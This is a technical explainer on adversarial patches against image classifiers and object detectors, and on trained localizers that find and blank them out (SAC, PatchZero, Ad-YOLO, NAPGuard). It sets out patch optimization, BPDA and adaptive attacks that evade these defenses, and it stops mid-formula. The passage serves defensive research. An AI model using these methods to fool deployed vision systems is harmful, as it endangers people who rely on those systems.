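# Finding and removing adversarial patches with trained localizers, and how these defenses hold up under adaptive attack

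## How patch attacks and patch removal work

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has set to make a computer-vision model fail. The attacker can paste it into a digital image, or print it and place it in view of a camera. A patch is one kind of adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a neural network give a wrong output. Most adversarial examples change every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, while a patch changes only a few percent of the pixels but can change them by any amount. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a patch as a sticker and put it on a table with a banana and a notebook. VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labeled the scene a banana with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and a toaster with 99% confidence afterward. People can see such a sticker,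 but many vision systems run with nobody checking each image, and a person who noticed it might take it for art.

The model under attack may be a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, or an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. One family of defenses leaves the model unchanged and adds a component in front of it to find the patch and remove it from the image. These defenses do well against attackers who are unaware of them. An attacker who knows about the component can optimize the patch against it too, and much of the research since 2018 is about how much protection then remains.

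### The attack as an optimization

Take a clean image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, its correct labels $y$, and a detector $h$. A function $A(x,l,P)$ places the patch $P$ at location $l$ in the image. The detector's loss $\mathcal L$ is the number that its training pushed down, and it measures how far the output lies from the correct labels. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, write the attack as a search for the patch that pushes this number up as far as possible:

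$$\hat P(x,l)=\underset{P:\ \|P\|_\infty\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal L\big(h(A(x,l,P));\,y\big)$$

The condition under the "arg max" caps the largest absolute pixel value at $\epsilon$, the attack budget. In an attack on the whole image, $\epsilon$ is tiny because the change has to stay invisible. Liu and colleagues set it to 1, the full range of pixel values, so the attacker can use any color. The attacker is still limited to one square of a given size per image.

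No formula yields the best patch directly, so the attacker improves it in small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$P^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathbb P}\Big(P^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{P^{t}}\,\mathcal L(h(A(x,l,P^{t}));y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla$ gives, for every patch pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, and the attacker moves each pixel that way by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value outside the permitted range. Liu and colleagues used 200 steps of 0.01, enough to take a pixel from black to white and back. In one step, a pixel at 0.50 with a positive gradient moves to 0.51, and a pixel already at 1.00 stays there.

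PGD's reputation comes largely from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They described robust training as two nested problems, in which an attacker maximizes the loss over the allowed changes and the trainer minimizes that worst-case loss. They restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around an image and reached nearly the same final loss each time, so they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence covers small changes to whole images, on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and networks that pass usable gradients all the way through. A defense that makes a hard yes-or-no decision about each pixel blocks the gradient, so a failed PGD attack on it is weak evidence that no working patch exists.

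The patch in the first formula fits one image and one location. A universal patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen, so the attacker averages over many. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, use this form:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim X}\big[\mathcal L(f(\mathcal A(x,\delta,t)),y)\big]+\lambda L_{tv}(\delta)$$

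Here $\delta$ is the patch, $f$ the detector, and $t$ a transformation such as a rotation or a change of scale. The loss is typically the detector's confidence in the object, so the attacker now minimizes it. The last term makes the patch smoother by penalizing abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. Averaging over random transformations is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and Brown and colleagues used a variant of it to make their sticker work at different places, sizes and angles. A universal patch suits a printed sticker, but an image-specific patch is a harder test for a defense, because an attacker who can tailor the patch to each image can also use the universal one.

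Attacks on detectors also differ in their goal. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, such as a pedestrian. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. The toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues has a similar effect on a classifier. According to *DPatch* (2018), a paper on attacking object detectors, the sticker works because the attacker trains it to stand out more than the other objects in the scene, which leads the model to report the attacker's chosen class.

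### Why a small patch reaches far

A patch can fool a model without touching its target. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) fooled the classifier Inception v3 with noise on 2% of the pixels, none of them over the main object. Detectors have the same weakness because distant parts of an image can influence their predictions. A fast detector such as YOLO processes the whole image in one pass through many layers. Each unit combines several neighboring units from the layer below, so its receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, grows with depth until it spans the whole image. This normally helps because surroundings are informative, such as when a road makes a car more likely.

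Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, showed that a patch can impair the detection of objects it does not cover. They placed a patch of 100 by 100 pixels in the top-left corner of images of 416 by 416, which is under 6% of the area, and kept only images where no object of the attacked class overlapped it. Patches optimized for each image lowered the mean average precision of YOLOv2 (mAP, a score out of 100 defined in the section on scoring below) from 76.04 to 55.42. The scores for trains and airplanes fell by almost 35 points. A plain white square in the same corner left the mAP at 76.33, and a square of random noise left it at 76.20, so the damage came from the optimized pattern and not from covering the corner. A universal patch for each class did about as much harm on a separate half of the images, lowering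 the mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. In this setting, at least, tailoring the patch to each image gave the attacker very little advantage.

One remedy is to change the detector. When Saha and colleagues rebuilt YOLOv2's later layers to shrink its receptive fields, the patch lost its effect (59.55 without the attack, 59.57 with it), but the score on clean images dropped by 17 points. Penalizing the detector during training for relying on pixels outside an object's box kept the clean score at 76.09, but the score still fell to 64.84 under attack. A simpler remedy is to paint over the patch. The blank white square in the corner did no harm, so painting over a patch on the background should undo most of its effect. When the patch is on the object itself, the pixels beneath it are lost, and the detector has to rely on the rest of the object.

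### Locate, complete, fill, predict

Defenses built on this idea share a four-step pipeline, and the defense by Liu and colleagues includes every step. First, a localizer decides which pixels belong to a patch. Theirs is a patch segmenter, a neural network that gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch; pixels above 0.5 go into a mask, a map with 1 for patch and 0 for everything else. The segmenter may miss parts of the patch, particularly if the attacker has designed the patch to evade it, so a shape-completion step extends the mask until it covers a whole patch of an assumed shape, such as a square. The fill step then replaces the masked pixels. The simplest fill is the pixel-by-pixel product $\hat x = x\odot(1-\hat M)$, which turns everything under the mask $\hat M$ black and leaves the rest unchanged. Finally, the downstream model, which is the classifier or detector being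 protected, makes its prediction from the filled image. The downstream model doesn't need retraining, so the same front end can serve many detectors. Other defenses skip the completion step, or fill with gray, a mean color or repainted scenery instead of black.

An attacker can also target each step of the defense. A non-adaptive attack optimizes the patch against the downstream model alone. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defense to target the whole pipeline, so the patch must still damage the prediction while also evading the localizer or corrupting the mask. The two are easy to confuse because researchers call both white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows a model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a non-adaptive attack, that model is only the downstream one, while an adaptive attacker has the same access to the defense's models.

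### How researchers score attacks and defenses

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two regions match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Under a common rule, a detector's box is correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

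Average precision (AP) builds on that rule. Suppose a test set contains four people and a detector returns five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Each time a box finds a new person, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The detector misses the fourth person, who counts as 0. The AP for the class "person" is the average of these four values, 0.69. Benchmarks smooth the precision values in slightly different ways, which changes the figure a little. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP. If AP is 0.69 for people and 0.81 for cars, mAP is 0.75. Papers often multiply these numbers by 100.

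AP does not distinguish between kinds of attack. In the example, AP drops to 0.42 if a patch hides the second person. It drops to 0.44 if a patch instead adds one false "person" with the highest confidence, although the detector still finds the same three people. Saha and colleagues wanted to measure blindness, so they removed false boxes at the patch before computing their scores.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker achieves their goal. If a patch makes a detector miss the person in 40 of 100 images, the rate is 40%. The rate depends on the goal, since forcing one particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label.

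IoU can also measure the accuracy of the mask itself, but the score depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a localizer covers 9,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel patch in one image and 10 pixels of a 100-pixel patch in another, with no false alarms. Averaging the two images' scores gives an IoU of 0.5, while pooling all the pixels first gives 0.89, because the larger patch contributes most of the pixels. Zheng and colleagues report both.

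### The first localizers, and how they fell

The earliest localizers were hand-written rules. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treated the patch as an unwanted watermark. His defense computes a saliency map, which records how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's answer. On a patched image the strong values cluster at the patch, while in natural photographs they are more spread out. The defense selects the strong pixels, cleans up small holes in the selection, discards regions below a minimum area and blacks out the selected pixels that remain. Against LaVAN patches that covered 2% of the image and targeted a chosen wrong class, it restored the right label in more than 93% of cases. It also misclassified 12% of clean images, since a photograph's real subject can form a dense cluster too.

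*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) locates likely patches using only the image. Optimized patches tend to look like dense noise, with sharp changes from one pixel to the next. The method scales the size of these changes to a map $g(x)$ between 0 and 1 and selects blocks of 15 by 15 pixels whose average $g(x)$ exceeds 0.1. It then darkens each pixel in those blocks in proportion to the change there, $x\odot(1-\lambda g(x))$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. On ImageNet validation images with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, the defense raised Inception v3's accuracy from 11.0% to 70.9%. On clean images, it lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 71.1%.

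Both papers included some test against an informed attacker. Hayes broke his own defense by scattering the altered pixels over the whole image. When 2% of the pixels were altered this way, the defense restored 4.6% of the labels. Scattered pixels are not strictly a patch, so the result left open whether a compact patch could also break the defense. Naseer and colleagues attacked their own defense with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense in the forward pass and replaces it with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. The attack succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% with no defense, and they concluded that their method was by far the most resistant of those they compared.

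In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested these defenses against compact patches placed only in the corners of the image, which is a weaker attack than most. They first reproduced most of the published robustness with an attack that ignored the defense, then ran the same attack adapted to account for it. The table gives the share of images that the defended classifier still labeled correctly.

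| Defense | Attack takes the defense into account | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | no | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradient smoothing | yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | no | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The simplest form of BPDA, which computes gradients as if the masking step changed nothing, was enough to break digital watermarking. For gradient smoothing, Chiang and colleagues let the gradient flow through the darkening operation. The block search and its threshold still blocked part of the gradient, but enough got through for the attack to work. Naseer and colleagues had ignored the defense on the backward pass and aimed for one particular wrong label, whereas Chiang and colleagues accepted any wrong label. Both differences probably mattered. Accuracy under any one attack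 is only an upper limit on true robustness, and here that limit had been far too high.

Researchers responded to the failure of the hand-made defenses in two ways. Some developed certified defenses, which prove for a given image that no patch of a stated size can change the model's answer. Chiang and colleagues proposed the first, and according to *PatchCleanser* (2021), a later certified defense, the failure of the hand-made methods inspired this line of work. Others still located the patch but replaced the fixed rule with a trained network. Liu and colleagues argue that a learned segmenter is more powerful than predefined criteria and, unlike them, can be trained against attacks on itself (self-adversarial training).

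Saha and colleagues had already found that an attacker can fool a trained patch detector. They trained a network to classify whether an image contained a patch, and it was right on 98.27% of attacked images. When they added a term to the patch optimization that rewarded fooling this network, its accuracy dropped to 5.54%. The patch remained almost as harmful to YOLOv2, with an mAP of 57.66 against 56.24 before. The network classified only whole images and had not been trained on patches made to fool it. They suggested training the attack and the detector against each other as the next step, but did not do this themselves.

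### A common yardstick

For years each new defense was tested with its own attacks, patch sizes and datasets, which made the published numbers hard to compare. The benchmark of Zheng and colleagues runs the same tests on 11 defenses. Two segment patches pixel by pixel, including the method of Liu and colleagues, two detect patches as boxes, and three rely on prior knowledge of what patches look like, including local gradient smoothing. Two more use generative models, and the last two are certified. The benchmark also covers 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors, from YOLOv2 to the transformer-based DDETR, which together yield 94 types of patch, some plain noise and others shaped like dogs or cartoon figures.

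Zheng and colleagues applied every patch to images from the public INRIA-Person and MS COCO collections, and scaled or padded the images to 416 by 416 pixels. The resulting dataset has 94,000 images, with 56,400 for training defenses and 37,600 for testing them. APRICOT, an earlier collection of photographed patches, has 1,011 images. The task is detecting people, and the metrics are AP for "person" at an IoU of 0.5, attack success rate, overlap between predicted and true masks, and running time per image.

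All 94 patches in the dataset are universal, so it does not include the stronger image-specific attacks. Zheng and colleagues call the dataset white-box because the attacker knew the detector, but the patches were made without regard to any defense. They test adaptive attacks in a separate experiment in the same paper.

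## Training a network to mark patch pixels, and hardening it

A trained localizer learns to recognize patches from examples that its builders generate by running an attack. Patches optimized only against the downstream model are the easiest to generate, but an attacker who also optimizes against the localizer produces patches that look different. Builders therefore harden the localizer by training it on patches optimized against both models.

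### Learning from saved patches

Liu and colleagues first used ordinary supervised learning to train the network that marks patch pixels in their defense, Segment and Complete (SAC). They built training data from two datasets, COCO (everyday photographs) and xView (overhead imagery). For each dataset, they ran the image-specific PGD attack on Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. They saved 50,000 attacked images for training and 5,000 for validation. Every patch was 100 by 100 pixels, and they scaled the training images to 500 by 500, so each patch filled 4% of the image.

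The segmenter is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages to gather context and then expands it again, adding back fine detail from the early layers. Liu and colleagues gave it only 16 filters in its first layer, which makes it much smaller than the detector. It outputs a patch probability $\hat M_{ij}$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The training loss is the binary cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true mask $M$:

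$$\mathcal L_{BCE}(\hat M,M)=-\sum_{i,j}\big[M_{ij}\log\hat M_{ij}+(1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat M_{ij})\big]$$

For a patch pixel, $M_{ij}$ is 1, so only the first term counts. A predicted patch probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. For a background pixel, only the second term counts, and the loss rises with the predicted patch probability. In both cases, confident mistakes give the largest losses.

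During training, Liu and colleagues replaced each attacked image with its clean original 30% of the time, at random. The correct mask for a clean image is empty, so every pixel the network marks there adds to the loss, which discourages false alarms. Training ran for five epochs (passes over the data) and took about three hours on a single GPU.

The saved images stay the same throughout this training, and the attack used to make them did not take the segmenter into account. An adaptive attacker can easily get past the trained segmenter. On COCO, patches of 100 by 100 pixels lowered the undefended detector's mAP from 49.0 to 14.4. With the segmenter added, an adaptive attack lowered it to 18.7, so the segmenter recovered about an eighth of the loss.

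### Self-adversarial training

Liu and colleagues then harden the segmenter by attacking it while they train it. For each training image $x$ they pick a random location $l$, hold the segmenter's weights $\theta$ fixed, and search for the patch that makes the segmenter's output as wrong as possible:

$$\hat P_{s\text{-}AT}(x,l)=\underset{P:\ \|P\|_\infty\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal L_{BCE}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\,M\big)$$

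$PS_\theta$ is the segmenter, and $A$ pastes the patch into the image as before. The formula has the same shape as the attack on a detector, but the loss now measures errors in the mask and not errors in the detected objects. PGD solves it with 200 steps of 0.01. The trainer then holds the patch fixed and updates the weights to reduce the loss on the clean image and on the patched one:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathcal L_{BCE}\big(PS_\theta(x),\mathbf 0\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{x,l}\,\mathcal L_{BCE}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,\hat P_{s\text{-}AT}(x,l))),M\big)\Big]$$

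Here $\mathbf 0$ is the empty mask of a clean image. The objective weights clean images by $\lambda = 0.3$ and attacked images by 0.7. Each new batch of patches attacks the updated segmenter, so the examples change as it improves. This applies the nested scheme of Mądry and colleagues to the localizer.

An attack on a detector needs the correct box and class of every object in the image, because it pushes the output away from them. An attack on the segmenter needs only the true patch mask, which the trainer knows from placing the patch, so any patch-free images can be used without human annotation. The loss uses the segmenter's probabilities before the 0.5 threshold, so the gradient reaches the patch without a differentiable approximation of the threshold.

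The downstream model does not appear in either formula, so the attack takes less computation because each PGD step runs only the small U-Net. The segmenter also needs no retraining when the detector changes. Liu and colleagues put the same segmenter in front of SSD, a single-pass detector. On clean images, SSD's mAP was 44.5 alone and 44.4 with the defense. Patches of 100 by 100 pixels made with MIM, a version of PGD with momentum, lowered it to 10.4 without the defense and 38.5 with it. However, the segmenter's initial training had used patches made against Faster R-CNN, so it was not wholly independent of detectors.

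Hardening is still the most compute-intensive part of the training. One epoch took about eight hours on COCO and four on xView with ten GPUs, while the initial training took three hours on one GPU. Adversarial training of the detector itself takes far more computation. When Liu and colleagues tried it as a baseline, with only 30 PGD steps per image, each COCO epoch took 32 hours on the same ten GPUs. After ten epochs, the detector scored 40.2 on clean COCO images and 18.6 on images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. They acknowledge that longer training or better settings might have improved it, but they didn't have the computing resources for that.

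### How much hardening adds

Liu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on three versions of the defense to measure how much each part contributes. The table gives mAP by patch size, in pixels per side. The version in the last row adds shape completion.

| | COCO, 75 | COCO, 100 | COCO, 125 | xView, 50 | xView, 75 | xView, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
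| Segmenter trained on saved patches | 23.3 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| With self-adversarial training | 41.5 | 40.5 | 36.6 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion as well | 43.6 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

On COCO, self-adversarial training provides most of the robustness. With 100 by 100 pixel patches, it raised mAP by 21.8 points, and shape completion added 3.5. On xView, self-adversarial training raised mAP by only 4.3 points, from 11.1 to 15.4, and shape completion added more than that. Liu and colleagues note that self-adversarial training helped especially on COCO but do not explain the difference.

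Hardening gains fewer points on xView than on COCO partly because the undefended detector scores only 27.2 mAP on clean xView images, against 49.0 on COCO, which leaves fewer points to recover. But hardening still helps less on xView when the gains are measured as a share of the mAP lost to the attack. With 100 by 100 pixel patches on COCO, the unhardened segmenter recovered 12% of the lost mAP, and hardening raised this to 75%. On xView, the share rose from 26% to 46%.

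The xView segmenter may have had less hardening. Its single epoch took half as long as the one on COCO with the same number of PGD steps per image, which suggests about half as many images and weight updates. If so, a few more epochs would close some of the gap. The images may also be a cause, because overhead scenes are full of small objects and fine structure. A patch may blend in more easily there, and a few unmasked pixels may do more harm. The large gain from shape completion on xView fits this explanation, since completion helps most when a segmenter finds much of a patch but leaves holes. The ablation reports only mAP, which can't show how much each cause contributes. Measuring the overlap between predicted and true masks under attack would show whether the segmenter missed whole patches or only pieces.

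The ablation also has no version hardened from scratch, so it doesn't show whether the 55,000 saved images improve the final segmenter or only give the hardening a convenient starting point.

### Training against the whole pipeline

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, harden their segmenter on patches that attack the localizer and the downstream model together. This is closer to what an informed attacker would do. Their segmenter is PSPNet, a network that pools information over regions of several sizes before it classifies each pixel. It starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet and adds about 47 million parameters to a classifier that has 25.5 million. The fill step replaces the masked pixels with the mean pixel value of the dataset, $\bar x$:

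$$\hat x=x\odot(1-\hat M)+\bar x\odot\hat M$$

The segmenter sometimes misses pixels at the border of a patch, so Xu and colleagues widen the predicted mask by a few pixels before they fill it. They train on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with patches of random size at random locations.

In the first stage of training, the patches attack only the downstream model, as in SAC's saved images. Once the segmenter begins to converge, Xu and colleagues switch to attacks on the full pipeline and generate new patches at every training step against the current weights. To get a gradient through the 0.5 threshold, the attacks use BPDA with a smooth sigmoid in place of the threshold. Xu and colleagues say that attacking the full pipeline from the start would produce misleading patches, because an untrained segmenter's gradients are essentially random. They also say that the two stages speed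 up training and improve robustness, but they give no comparison with a segmenter trained in one stage.

They tested the defense on ImageNet photographs, RESISC-45 (aerial scenes in 45 classes), object detection in PASCAL VOC, and UCF101 (short videos of human actions). The table gives accuracy for the classifiers and AP at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over classes, for the VOC detector. AutoPGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. "Perfect mask" means the fill step received the patch's true location.

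| Test and attack | Clean, no defense | Attacked, no defense | Perfect mask | PatchZero, non-adaptive attack | PatchZero, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD, 2% patch | 81.6 | 14.4 | 81.4 | 75.6 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet, AutoPGD, 2% patch | 81.6 | 9.4 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 70.0 |
| RESISC-45, PGD, 9% patch | 92.9 | 3.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| RESISC-45, AutoPGD, 9% patch | 92.9 | 1.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
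| VOC, PGD, 120 × 120 patch | 76.4 | 10.9 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 60.0 |
| UCF101, PGD, 10% patch | 94.6 | 4.0 | 93.1 | not reported | 82.7 |
| UCF101, AutoPGD, 10% patch | 94.6 | 0.0 | 93.1 | not reported | 76.2 |

The defense lowered performance on clean inputs by at most about one point and kept much of the performance in every test. Losses to the adaptive attack ranged from about 6 points on RESISC-45 and VOC to 20 points on ImageNet with PGD. The attack settings also differed. On ImageNet, the PGD attacker could change a pixel by the full range of values, while the AutoPGD attacker could change it by at most 30% of that range. The VOC attacker had the same 30% limit, which a printed patch would not have. This limit restricts the attacker but can also make the patch harder to spot. The VOC results do not measure how the defense performs against an unrestricted patch.

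Xu and colleagues also report that PatchZero beats PatchCleanser, the certified defense, by 13 points on ImageNet under the non-adaptive attack. PatchCleanser kept 64.3% accuracy against non-adaptive PGD patches, more than the 55.5% that PatchZero kept against adaptive ones. These two percentages are not directly comparable because, as Xu and colleagues note, certified defenses do not lend themselves to the same adaptive attack.

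Xu and colleagues' measurements of the masks on RESISC-45 partly explain the adaptive loss. The segmenter marked 99.8% of the patch pixels against non-adaptive AutoPGD patches and 98.8% against adaptive ones, and in both cases 99.1% of the marked pixels belonged to a patch. Accuracy, however, fell from 85.0% to 76.4%. The patches all covered the same share of the image, so the segmenter can have missed the entire adaptive patch in at most about 1.2% of the images. Most of the lost accuracy probably came from images in which the mask covered nearly the whole patch and left a few pixels exposed. They report that the exposed pixels lie mainly at the border and can affect the prediction.

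Xu and colleagues argue that training a segmenter against an attacker stabilizes in practice, even though the attacker can always adapt to the latest segmenter, and that the trained segmenter reliably finds adaptive patches. Their evidence is that it withstands new patches from the kinds of attack used to train it. An attacker with a different objective or a better approximation of the threshold could still do more damage.

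The paper describes three ways the defense can fail. The segmenter can miss a patch whose texture resembles the background, or it can leave a strip of the patch exposed. The defense can also fail despite a correct mask if the patch covers the main object. The defense runs quickly, processing the full ImageNet validation set in 12 minutes on one GPU, compared with 8 minutes for the classifier alone and 758 for PatchCleanser.

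### Localizers that draw boxes

A localizer can also be an object detector trained to detect patches as objects. *Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adds a single patch class to YOLOv2 to make Ad-YOLO. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 outputs four numbers for position and size, one for confidence, and one probability per class. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, which has 20 classes, YOLOv2 outputs 25 numbers per box and Ad-YOLO outputs 26. The rest of the network keeps its structure. Ad-YOLO has no fill step because it relies on YOLOv2's ability to detect overlapping objects, here a person and the patch on their chest.

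They used adversarial training to get training patches that were effective and varied. They made patches against an ordinary YOLOv2, retrained the detector on images with those patches, and made new patches against the retrained detector. Three rounds of this gave them four detectors, including the original. They ran five attacks from different starting points against each detector and saved 10 patches during each attack. They used 160 of the resulting 200 patches for training and 40 for testing. Most of the variety came from the rounds of retraining, because patches made against the same detector looked alike, while those made against different detectors varied a great deal.

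On INRIA test images without patches, Ad-YOLO detected people with an AP of 86.91, compared with 88.13 for YOLOv2. With unseen patches on unseen people, Ad-YOLO's AP was 77.82, and it located the patches themselves with an AP of 83.91. Ji and colleagues then optimized patches directly against each detector. YOLOv2's AP fell to 33.93, that of the best adversarially trained detector to 61.65, and Ad-YOLO's only to 80.31. The Ad-YOLO result is suspiciously high, because patches made for other detectors had lowered its AP to 77.82, and an attack with full access to Ad-YOLO should lower it at least as far. If Ji and colleagues placed the patches the same way in both tests, the attack probably didn't find the worst patch.

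They say the method takes no more compute than normal training, but that counts the final training run and not the compute used to make the patches. Training each detector took four GPUs for four days and each attack took one GPU for a day, so the five detectors and 20 attacks took about 100 GPU-days. The two training stages of SAC's COCO segmenter took about three and a half GPU-days, on slower GPUs and not counting the time to generate the saved images.

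*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turns YOLOv5 into a detector whose only class is "patch" and runs it as a separate component. It targets naturalistic patches, which a generative model makes to look like an ordinary picture, such as a dog or a flower. These patches are hard to tell apart from the rest of a photograph because their fine detail is similar to that of their surroundings.

Their training method makes ordinary patches harder to find in the same way. A Laplacian operator $\nabla^2$ measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbors, and subtracting it from the image, $G(x)=x-\nabla^2x$, sharpens everything. In a sharpened image the surroundings also have strong fine detail, so a noisy patch stands out less. The detector trains on both versions with the loss

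$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_d+\alpha\,\mathcal L_a+\beta\,\mathcal L_p$$

where $\mathcal L_d$ is the normal detection loss on the original image and $\mathcal L_a$ is the same loss on the sharpened one. The term $\mathcal L_p$ is the mean squared difference between the network's internal features for the two versions, so it rewards the detector for responding to both in the same way. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 10. When the detector is in use, they also blur the regions of the image that are richest in smooth, natural content, so that the patch stands out.

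Wu and colleagues tested the detector in *NAPGuard* (2024) on 25 patches from eight published attacks. According to the paper's supplement, only seven of those patches appeared in training, two of them naturalistic. The plain one-class detector reached an AP of 76.84 on the whole test set. The special training loss raised this to 91.89, and blurring raised it slightly further, to 92.24. Wu and colleagues also retrained Ad-YOLO on the same patches, with YOLOv5 as its network, and it reached only 54.88. They think its many other classes distract it from the features of patches.

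SAC scored 20.31 in this comparison and PatchZero 10.70, but these numbers are hard to interpret. The dataset has no pixel-level masks, so Wu and colleagues trained both segmenters with their original settings, not on the new patches. They also converted the masks to boxes before scoring, and a few stray pixels can make a box far too large. In a separate test, blacking out NAPGuard's boxes before running YOLOv5 raised YOLOv5's AP for people by 44.15 points on average for five types of ordinary patch, and by 19.27 points for three types of naturalistic patch. The attackers who made these patches did not know about NAPGuard.

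### Which errors the training attack looks for

Self-adversarial training searches for any error in the mask, whether or not the error would help an attacker. If it could make the segmenter accurate on every possible patch, the fill step would remove them all, whatever the downstream model. But PGD finds one bad patch per image at a time, and the segmenter still makes mistakes after training, some of which may help an attacker.

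A small error adds little to the training loss. If the segmenter misses a whole patch of 100 by 100 pixels, 10,000 pixels are wrong, but if it misses only a strip two pixels wide along one edge, 200 are wrong. The attack used in training will therefore favor patches that the segmenter misses completely, or that cause large false alarms elsewhere. A real attacker can succeed with just the strip if it still changes the prediction, as the exposed border pixels appear to have done in Xu and colleagues' test. Shape completion and a widened mask both address this problem without depending on the training attack.

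The training attack can also raise the loss without changing the mask. Lowering the probability at a patch pixel from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the loss by 2.30, even though the pixel was already missing from the mask. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 removes the pixel from the mask but raises the loss by only 0.04. An attacker who needs to uncover particular pixels has to push their probabilities below the threshold, but much of the training attack's optimization goes toward pixels that are already missing.

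Some of the patches found in this way would do no harm if the segmenter missed them. Saha and colleagues' white square had no effect on the detector, so marking every plain square does not improve the defense. A real attacker has no use for such patches, which probably helps to explain why hardening without the downstream model worked so well on COCO.

The joint attack in PatchZero searches for errors that do harm, including small ones, but it needs labeled task data, runs the downstream model at every step, and covers only that model's weaknesses. If the sigmoid stand-in gives poor gradients, the training patches will be weak, and a test with the same stand-in will not reveal this. Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard have no training attack on the localizer. Their training patches target person detectors, so training does not prepare them for a patch optimized to escape the "patch" class.

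All of these methods also depend on the optimizer that makes the patches. Xu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet segmenters on PGD, AutoPGD and Carlini–Wagner patches and tested each on all three types with non-adaptive attacks. Carlini–Wagner patches, which tend to be fainter, harmed the undefended classifier least, leaving 49.6% accuracy, but were the hardest to find. Training on faint patches prepared a segmenter for conspicuous ones much better than the reverse. With the segmenter trained on Carlini–Wagner patches, accuracy was 77.4% against that type and nearly 81% against the other two. With the one trained on AutoPGD patches, accuracy was 81.1% against AutoPGD patches and 67.0% against Carlini–Wagner patches.

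Patch shape seems to matter less for a network that classifies individual pixels. On a set with diamond, octagonal and rectangular patches, an attack lowered an undefended detector's mAP from 27.33 to 0. With a PatchZero segmenter trained only on square patches, the detector's mAP was 20.67.

Scale is a greater problem. Liu and colleagues used one patch size for their saved images, and on COCO their hardened segmenter undid 75% of the damage from 100-pixel patches but 68% from 125-pixel patches. They also trained a separate segmenter for photographs of printed patches, with four times as many filters in the first layer, because the photographs differed so much from the digital patches. NAPGuard's training images all measured 416 by 416 pixels. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a paper on attacks against driving systems, reports that NAPGuard located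 patches with an AP of 99.46 on INRIA images, which were part of its training data. On four sets of high-resolution images, the AP was between 42.92 and 58.15 because NAPGuard often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch.

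## Completing the mask from an assumed patch shape

A hardened segmenter still leaves parts of some patches unmarked. But the defender may know the patch's shape, for example that it is a square, which the attacker can't change by choosing different colors. Liu and colleagues use this knowledge in SAC's shape-completion step. It takes the segmenter's raw mask and covers every square the patch could occupy if the segmenter made only a limited number of mistakes.

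### Every square close to the raw mask

The Hamming distance $d_H$ between two masks is the number of pixels at which they differ. If a patch has 10,000 pixels and the segmenter marks 9,000 of them plus 500 pixels of background, the raw mask is at distance 1,500 from the true one. Dividing by the patch's area gives 0.15, which makes errors comparable across patch sizes. For a chosen limit $\gamma$, Liu and colleagues want a completed mask $\hat M_{SC}$ with this property:

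$$\text{if}\quad\frac{d_H(\hat M_{PS},M)}{\|M\|_H}\le\gamma\quad\text{then}\quad \hat M_{SC}(i,j)\ge M(i,j)\ \text{ for all } i,j$$

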